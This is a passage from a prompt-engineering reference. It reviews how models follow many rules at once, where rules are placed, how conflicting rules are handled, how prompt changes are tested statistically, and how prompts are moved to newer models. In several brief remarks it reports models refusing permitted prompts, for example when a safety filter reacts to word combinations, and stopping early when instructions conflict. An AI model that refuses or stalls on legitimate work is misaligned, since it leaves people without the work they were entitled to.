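The BlueWave Chromebook is actually $750 cheaper than the
TechPro Desktop: it costs $249.99, and the desktop costs $999.99.
```

This takes only 19 words, fewer than the misleading version. The correction fits once the offer of further help is gone.

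The last line of the prompt is there to keep the length limit from shortening the model's reasoning. The shop's 2023 prompt has the model write four reasoning steps before the reply, and a general 30-word limit could shorten those steps as well. For a current model that reasons separately, the developer can leave the line out if tests show no difference.

The exception for longer replies matters when a customer has made several mistakes or needs a safety warning. The model may still reply too briefly, so the developer should test the prompt on messages with false assumptions and check that every reply corrects them.

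## Many instructions in one prompt: number, position and conflict

The revised length instruction for the computer shop contains four rules: stay near 30 words, correct false assumptions, give the prices, and cut greetings first. The shop also has rules about tone, products and layout. A model can reliably follow each rule when a developer tests that rule alone, but still break at least one in many replies when the prompt includes them all.

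### Rules kept and perfect replies

If a model keeps each of n rules with probability p, and failures are independent, it keeps all of them with probability pⁿ, as with the steps of a procedure. For p = 0.97:

| Number of rules | Replies that keep every rule (%) | Average number of broken rules per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 54 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 30 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 9 | 2.4 |

Per-rule adherence is 97% in every row, so a developer who measures only that would see no difference between the four prompts. The share of perfect replies matters most when any single failure is serious, such as omitting a legally required notice. For a list of style preferences, per-rule adherence may be the fairer measure.

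If the failures aren't independent, the share of replies that follow all ten rules could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. It would be 97% if the same replies broke every rule, and 70% if no reply broke more than one.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts of 1 to 12 rules and used a program to check every rule. Failures were nearly independent. The average correlation between two rules was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. The main exceptions were rules about the same feature. For example, a wrong number of sentences can break several rules at once.

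Independence can't hold for every model, though. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal probably breaks most of the rules together. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Model | Rules kept (%) | Replies that keep every rule (%) | Number of rules at which fewer than half of replies are perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 64.2 | 7 |
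| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 49.6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1 | 39.4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6 | 31.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4 | 12.4 | 2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed more rules than Gemini 3.1 Pro but wrote fewer perfect replies, so the choice of measure can change which model looks better.

### Predicting joint success

Testing each rule alone can be a poor way to predict how often a model will follow several rules at once. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same writing tasks with one to ten rules, such as including a keyword or writing in lowercase. They estimated the share of replies that would follow every rule by multiplying the success rates of the rules tested alone. These estimates were off by an average of 21 percentage points at five rules and 34 points at ten. When they multiplied rates measured with the other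 rules present, the error was only 4 and 2 points.

Multiplying the success rates of individual rules works only if those rates are measured with the full prompt, because a rule can become much harder to follow when the prompt contains others. In a programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 99% and 20%.

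A curve based only on the number of rules predicted about as well, and about 50 tasks for each number of rules were enough to fit it. It was less useful for predicting results with more rules than had been tested. Results for up to nine rules predicted the ten-rule result to within 3 points on average, but results for up to five missed it by 15 points. A developer who doubles the number of rules therefore needs to test again.

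Measured compliance also depends on the checking method. When GPT-4o judged replies to prompts with ten rules, it passed 66% of them, while a program found only 21% perfect.

A prompt's rules and its main task can also interfere with each other. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Mittal (2026) that combined format rules with tasks of growing difficulty. Adherence to the rules fell by between 2% and 21%, with the largest drops for rules about the end of the reply and almost none for prohibitions. One model's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 93% to 27% when it had to obey a format rule.

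### From 500 keywords to 5,000

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, pushed the number of rules much further. They had 20 models write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. Even the best model included only 68% of the words when there were 500. The decline took three shapes:

- o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then got worse quickly and became less consistent.
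- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a steady rate.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply at low numbers, then leveled off at around 7% to 15%.

When asked to include many words, the models mostly erred by leaving words out rather than by using a variant such as "accountable" for "accountability". Short outputs were part of the problem for some models. With 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to come from the list.

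These limits are already out of date. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models did so well with 500 words that Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of them at 5,000. GPT-5.5 dipped once at 4,000 but still included 99% at 5,000.

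Some failures were largely unrelated to forgetting instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude refused some prompts, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words, so Arize had to remove suspicious words from the list.

Arize concludes that developers can now put thousands of detailed instructions in one prompt, though it admits that the test checks only whether the model includes the required words. Even a report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words omits about 50.

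### Why there is no single limit

In Arize's tests, GPT-5.5 could include thousands of keywords, yet in Vasileva's, fewer than half of its replies were perfect once there were seven rules. The results differ partly because Arize counted individual words and Vasileva counted perfect replies. The kind of rule also matters. A keyword can go almost anywhere, and once the model has written it, the rule stays satisfied. But a rule about the number of paragraphs applies to the whole text, so one extra paragraph breaks it.

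In Vasileva's tests, models on average avoided a banned word 90% of the time and included required words 80% of the time, but wrote the right number of paragraphs only 40% of the time. With each added rule, structural rules lost about twice as much of their original success rate as rules about words did. Length limits and output layouts are also structural rules.

Vasileva concludes that models stop following instructions reliably beyond five or six rules. That limit is too low for many ordinary prompts, because the rules tested included odd ones, such as making every sentence longer than the last. Even with one rule, the models failed about 29% of the time. Raising the output cap from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens also moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to second.

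In Eliav's essay test, whose results for different formats came up earlier, newer models did much better with ten rules. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. These are the shares of perfect replies:

| Model | 10 rules (%) | 20 rules (%) | 40 rules (%) | 80 rules (%) | 120 or 160 rules (%) |
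|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

At 80 rules, three of Gemini's 160 replies and one of Qwen 27B's were perfect, though Eliav describes the result as zero for every model. No replies were perfect from 120 rules on.

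The compounding of small risks doesn't fully explain this collapse. If Sonnet 5 had kept each rule as reliably at 80 rules as at 10, about 60% of its replies would still have been perfect (0.938⁸). Eliav also found that the success rate fell just as low when counting only the five fixed rules. Five small risks can't combine into almost certain failure, so at least one of those rules must have become very hard to keep. The word-count range is a plausible candidate, since every required word adds to the length, but the published results don't confirm this.

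Eliav suggests redesigning a prompt once it has about 40 rules, for example by splitting it up or adding a separate check. The right number depends on the rules and the model. OpenAI says the later GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models, but gives no figure.

Real prompts can be hard to follow even with far fewer rules. Prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from the instructions of real agents, average 1,723 words and about 12 rules. The best model tested followed every rule in fewer than 30% of cases, according to Kutomanov.

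### Fewer rules or more reliable ones

If the model followed each rule 99% of the time instead of 97%, the share of perfect replies would rise from 74% to 90% with ten rules, and from 9% to 45% with 80. A developer can also enforce some rules in code. If code always handles five of ten rules, such as the layout and the spelling of product names, and the model follows each of the other five 97% of the time, 86% of replies are perfect.

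Vasileva tried three ways of improving results on the same prompts, each with three models. Having the model plan before writing didn't help. Letting it check and revise its reply raised the number of rules it could handle by only one or two, as did giving it five attempts and counting a success if any was perfect. The five attempts produced roughly two fifths of the gain that independent attempts would have, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Using multiple attempts in a product also requires a program that can recognize a perfect one.

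### System prompt or user message

Eliav also moved the same rules from the system prompt to the user message, where they came before the essay task. With 160 rules, the effect on per-rule adherence depended on the model:

| Model | Change when the rules moved to the user message (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 |
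| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 |

Qwen 27B's difference is weak evidence because the error margins seem to treat every rule check as independent, even though 160 checks came from each reply. The other three differences are large enough to justify testing both placements. But nobody in this experiment tried to override the rules, and a developer who moves the shop's rules into the user message may lose the priority that models learn to give the system prompt.

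### Before or after a long document

The order of rules within a list seems to matter mainly when the list is long. When Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared errors in the first and last thirds of the list, the models favored early rules most at around 150 to 200 keywords, and the bias shrank as longer lists overwhelmed them. In Vasileva's prompts of up to 12 rules, position made almost no difference. The direction of the bias also varied among older models. In an experiment that Kutomanov reviews, GPT-4 favored words early in a list, while Llama 3 8B favored late ones.

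Anthropic advises putting long documents before the question and says this improves performance across all models, but it gives no figure for the improvement.

Some evidence supports this. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that models used information best when it was at the very beginning or end of a long input. Putting the documents first places the question at the end. The *MMMT-IF* test scattered rules through conversations of up to 20 turns. When all the rules were repeated at the end of the input, the share that models followed rose by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

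But neither result compares a question before the documents with the same question after them. *Lost in the Middle* suggests that the beginning is as good a position as the end, and a repeated rule appears both early and late. One argument for putting the question first is that a model processes text from left to right, so it can use an earlier question while processing a document, but not a later one. A short question uses few tokens, so a developer could put it in both places and test whether this helps.

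Reminders are most useful when a lot of text has built up since the original instruction. For very long conversations, Anthropic recommends adding them to the user's turn. For long agent tasks with Claude Fable 5.1, it suggests following each round of results with a reminder to run tool calls in parallel.

Repeating an instruction within a single prompt may no longer be worthwhile. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that earlier Claude models sometimes needed instructions repeated or gave more weight to those near the end. The company has since removed duplicate tool instructions from Claude Code's system prompt and kept them in the tool descriptions. Keeping one copy also prevents the common mistake of updating a rule in one place and leaving the old version in another.

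### Rules that contradict each other

Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 80 rules form 3,160, so opportunities for conflict grow much faster than the number of rules. Vasileva's software rejected about 32% of random combinations of four rules as incompatible, and about 98% of combinations of twelve. Most business prompts have less peculiar rules, but the people who write them rarely check every pair.

Conflicts are especially easy to miss when instructions come from several sources. Claude Code combines a system prompt, the user's request, project notes and skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work. In records of its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found requests in which one instruction called for documentation "as appropriate" and another banned code comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so.

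The old system prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic added this rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments, though it knew the rule would sometimes be wrong, for instance with very complex code. The new prompt tells Claude to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has. This leaves fewer conflicts because the number of comments now depends on the project. Anthropic doesn't report a separate test of this change.

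Ranking roles doesn't resolve a conflict between two rules in the same system prompt, because both have the same rank. Vasileva tested how models choose in such conflicts, using 444 prompts with rules that no reply could satisfy together, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". In conflicts of this kind, models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. But when a ban on digits conflicted with a requirement for numbers that add up to a given sum, they followed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. The choices were consistent across models, but a developer would have had trouble predicting them.

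A model may also stop working when instructions conflict, instead of choosing between them. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to instructions in skills and other files, and that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make it pause early. OpenAI recommends checking these files and stating which instructions take priority. One of its sample prompts puts the user's instructions above a skill's, and another asks the model to name the file that made it stop and quote the relevant line. The model may misidentify the cause, but the developer can start testing by removing the line it quoted.

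OpenAI's priority rule suits a personal coding assistant, where the user is usually in charge. It would be a mistake for the shop's refund procedure, because a customer could then ask the assistant to skip the identity check. The shop's developer could let customers choose the language and level of detail, but not which checks the assistant makes.

### When two devices collide

Two of the devices in this reference can easily conflict, as in this invented prompt:

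```
Explain each step to the customer.
Use at most 50 words.
```

This works if the customer has to do two things. If restoring a laptop takes eight steps, the model has about six words for each, and even "Hold the power button for ten seconds" takes seven. It can go over the limit, leave out steps or list them without explaining anything. If the steps matter more than the length, the developer could write:

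```
Include every step the customer has to take, in order.
Explain a step only if the customer could easily get it wrong.
Aim for at most 50 words. If the steps do not fit, use more
words. Never leave out a step.
```

If the chat window can't display more than 50 words, the priority has to be the other way around:

```
Never use more than 50 words.
If the steps do not fit, give the first few in full
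and offer to continue.
```

Both versions tell the model what to do when it can't follow every instruction, which the original prompt didn't specify. A model may still ignore a stated priority, as Geng and colleagues found with older models, so the developer should test the prompt with messages that trigger the conflict.

Stating a priority also can't resolve a conflict between an instruction and a constraint that software enforces. Suppose the shop's classification prompt includes an instruction to ask the customer when a message is unclear, but constrained decoding limits the output to "Billing", "Technical Support", "Account Management" and "General Inquiry". The model can't ask anything, however strongly the instruction is worded. The developer has to add a label such as "Needs clarification" and have the code send the customer a question whenever the model returns it.

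## Testing a prompt and moving it to another model

A delimiter, a numbered step or a length limit can help one model and hurt another, so developers have to test them on the model they use. Trying a new prompt on a few messages isn't enough, because the differences that matter are often only a few percentage points and replies can vary even when the prompt stays the same.

### A fair comparison

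To test whether the 30-word limit makes the computer shop's assistant less accurate, the developer first needs a fixed set of cases. These are mostly real customer messages, in roughly the proportions the shop receives them, with a note of what each reply has to get right. Rare but risky messages, such as ones with false assumptions or hidden instructions, can go in a second set so that they don't distort the average.

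The developer then runs both prompts, which differ only in the line about length, on every case. The model version, reasoning effort and token cap stay the same.

It also helps to run the old prompt twice on the same cases and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. If 5% of the shop's cases change from right to wrong or the reverse with no edit, a similar amount of change after an edit is little evidence that the edit had an effect.

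Here is an invented result for 1,000 messages:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 635 | 65 |
| Old prompt wrong | 35 | 265 |

The old prompt got 700 messages right and the new one got 670. Both prompts gave the same result on 900 messages, so only the other 100 help to decide between them. Of those, only the old prompt got 65 right, and only the new one got the other 35 right. If the new line made no difference, each of the 100 would be equally likely to favor either prompt, and 100 coin tosses give a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists it for comparing pass-or-fail results. The developer can also read the 65 messages that only the old prompt got right and look for what they have in common.

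### How many cases a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases. For one run per case, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v ÷ d²

where d is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect, and v measures how much the difference between the two prompts varies from case to case.

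If the new line lowers accuracy from 70% to 67%, d is 0.03. If the developer tests each prompt on its own set of messages, v is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.431, and each prompt needs about 3,760 messages. If both prompts get the same messages and the outcome differs between prompts for one in ten, v is about 0.10 and the test needs only about 870. Using the same messages helps because neither prompt can get an easier set.

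With only 100 shared messages, the test would have about a 16% chance of detecting the 3-point drop, and about one time in five the worse prompt would score at least as well as the old one. So a small test that shows no loss is weak evidence that there is none. If the shop gets 10,000 messages a month, the drop means 300 more wrong answers a month.

Running each message several times also reduces the noise. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller calculates that two runs per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions were chosen.

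Ten runs or ten rewordings of one message don't count as ten independent test cases. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, treating the questions as independent made the margin of error about a third of what it should have been.

### What an average hides

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) show in *Prompting Science Report 1* how much a result can depend on the definition of success. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, each with four options, and asked each question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt set a fixed answer format and another omitted it. The other two began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

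They then counted a question as passed if the model got it right all 100 times, at least 90 times or at least 51 times. The fixed format changed the share of questions passed by these amounts, compared with the prompt that left it out:

| Standard | GPT-4o (points) | GPT-4o mini (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right all 100 times | +8.6 | +12.1 |
| Right at least 90 times | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Right at least 51 times | +1.5 | −1.5 |

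The paper concludes that removing the format consistently made results worse, but this holds only for the two stricter standards. The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. The format may have made the answers steadier, or just easier to score.

The paper also reports that GPT-4o did not significantly beat random guessing at the strictest standard, which requires answering a question correctly 100 times in a row. It compares the roughly 30% of questions GPT-4o passed with the 25% a guesser would get right on a single attempt. This is unfair to the model, because a guesser would almost never pass a question at that standard.

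The right standard for a product depends on how serious a mistake would be. An assistant that has to check a caller's identity should do so every time. If code runs a prompt several times and takes the most common answer, being right more than half the time may be enough.

Using "Please" rather than "I order you" made no significant difference to GPT-4o's overall results. But the success rate differed by 61 percentage points on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These were the most extreme of 198 questions, but with 100 runs of each prompt, chance can't explain gaps that large. A developer who tests a new phrase on a handful of messages may therefore see a large improvement that disappears over the full set.

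### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic found that its April 2026 length limit did harm by removing lines from the prompt and testing again, a method called ablation. It now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep using ablations to measure the effect of each line. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic will also test it for longer before release and introduce it gradually.

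Testing each line of a 40-line prompt separately, with 870 cases per test, takes 34,800 runs, plus 870 for the full prompt. Even if no line mattered, about two of the 40 would appear to matter by chance at the 5% significance level. OpenAI suggests removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time. A developer could start that way, then test single lines only in the groups that make a difference.

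The effect of cutting a line can also depend on which other lines remain. If a prompt states the same rule twice, removing either copy may change nothing, but removing both lets the model break the rule. After deciding which lines to cut, the developer therefore has to test the shortened prompt as a whole.

An ablation can also make a useful line look useless. Suppose the shop's prompt has a line instructing the model to tell customers to stop using a laptop with a swollen battery. If none of the 870 test messages mentions a battery, removing the line won't change the score. Before deleting a line, a developer should find out why somebody added it and add test messages where it applies.

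### Shorter prompts for newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic report that instructions written for older models can be unnecessary or harmful for newer ones. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, setups with leaner system prompts scored roughly 10% to 15% higher, used 41% to 66% fewer tokens and cost 33% to 67% less. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. It doesn't give the number of runs or separate the effects of removing repeated instructions, removing examples and shortening tool descriptions.

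Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. It had found, for instance, that examples of how to use a tool made its newest models explore fewer options. It now recommends designing the tool so that its use is clear, for example by giving a to-do item a status field with the values "pending", "in_progress" and "completed".

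The 80% figure overstates how much guidance disappeared, because Anthropic moved the instructions for code review and verification into separate files that the model loads when needed. "No measurable loss" depends on how small a loss the evaluations can detect, which the company doesn't report. Its first tests of the April length limit had also found no loss.

Neither result shows that a customer-service prompt can shrink as much. A coding evaluation can check whether a program works, but the shop also cares whether the assistant is polite and follows the returns policy. The lines giving the shop's prices and returns period have to stay, because no model can infer them. OpenAI says customer-facing products may need explicit guidance on personality, warmth and formatting with GPT-5.5, whose default style is direct and task-oriented.

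The results also don't show that small models don't need the instructions. Anthropic made its cuts for its more advanced models and says older ones needed some of the rules. In Schabert and Peters's tests of business procedures, the smallest model benefited most from receiving one step at a time.

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026), a study from outside the companies, compared three pairs of models on 195 programming tasks. With two worked examples added to the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 8 more tasks on average, but GPT-4o solved only about 2 more. The trend went the other way with the Qwen models. With the examples, the older one solved about 4 fewer tasks and the newer one about 2 more.

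A test of 195 tasks is too small to establish differences of this size, and the models are old. The third pair also consisted of a small Mistral model and a much larger one, so it provides little evidence about model generations. The study gives reason to doubt that every new model needs less prompting, but it supports little beyond that.

### What breaks in a move

Some changes cause an error as soon as the developer switches models, which at least makes them easy to notice. Others change the replies or the bill without any warning. These examples come from Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*:

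| Old instruction or setting | What happens | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Only report high-severity issues" in a code review | Opus 5 may take this literally and report fewer problems | Ask for all problems and filter them in a second pass |
| "Answer directly", with a low token cap | Fable 5.2 still thinks at medium effort or above, and may reach the cap before it writes any reply | Lower the effort or raise the cap |
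| No effort setting | A move from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 raises the default from medium to high | Set the effort explicitly |
| Forcing the model to call a tool | Fable 5.2 returns an error | Name the tool in the instructions |

Advice can differ even between models of the same generation. Anthropic tells developers to remove old verification instructions for Opus 5 because they make it check its work too much. However, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends explicit instructions for checking work during long tasks. The same guide warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse.

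Some prompts need little or no rewriting for a new model. Anthropic says that Opus 5 works well with prompts written for Opus 4.8, and that moving from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 mostly means changing the model's name. The reasoning effort may still need retesting, because a setting with the same name can produce a different amount of thinking on each model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 提示指南*, the Chinese edition of another of its prompting guides.

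A better average score can also hide new mistakes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how relevant search results are. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older model had judged correctly. With another prompt, new versions misjudged many more of the cases their predecessors had got right, in nearly all the model families tested.

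*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these cases negative flips. As the title indicates, no single signal reliably predicts which answers will flip, so a developer has to rerun the old cases and look at the ones that changed.

OpenAI's advice on where to start has varied. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* told developers to run their existing prompts unchanged first, to get a baseline. For GPT-5.5, the company recommended starting again from the smallest prompt that does the job, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. A developer can do both:

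1. Run the old prompt on the old and new models and fix anything that causes an error.
2. Write a short prompt with only the goal, the facts the model needs and the firm rules, and run it on the new model.
3. Compare the two prompts case by case, and add back an old instruction only if it fixes a failure.
4. Keep the old model available while a small share of customers uses the new one.

The shop's short prompt might list what a good reply should do and leave out the five steps. If it fails on messages about televisions, the developer can add a line about products the shop doesn't sell and run the tests again.

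### Letting software write the prompt

Software can also search for a better prompt. The developer supplies a starting prompt, a set of test cases and a way of scoring replies, and an optimizer writes new versions and tests them.

*GEPA* (2025) describes a prompt optimizer that uses a language model to review records of its own attempts, including the reasoning and tool calls. The model diagnoses what went wrong, and the optimizer then tests a proposed change to the prompt. It also combines lessons from attempts with different strengths instead of building only on the one with the highest average. GEPA beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer at the time, by over 10%, and by 12% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It can often improve a prompt a lot after a few runs, while methods that retrain the model often need thousands.

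Competition problems are easy to score because each has one right answer, but customer-service replies are much harder. An optimizer improves only what the score measures. If the shop scored replies only on brevity and correct prices, the optimizer might remove the instruction to correct false assumptions.

Optimizers also make it easy to mistake luck for progress, because they try so many prompts. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 messages, and any two prompts get different results on 10 messages. The best of the 20 will typically score about 4 points above their average by chance. The developer should keep some messages out of the search and use them only for the final comparison. The same applies to somebody who rewrites a prompt by hand 20 times and keeps the best version.

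People can still improve the prompts the software finds. In a case study in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, combining automatic search with human revision worked best. Someone who knows the shop's returns policy could check the winning prompt for promises of refunds the shop won't pay. When a new model comes out, the developer can run the search again with the same cases, which may be quicker than working out by hand which old instructions still help.
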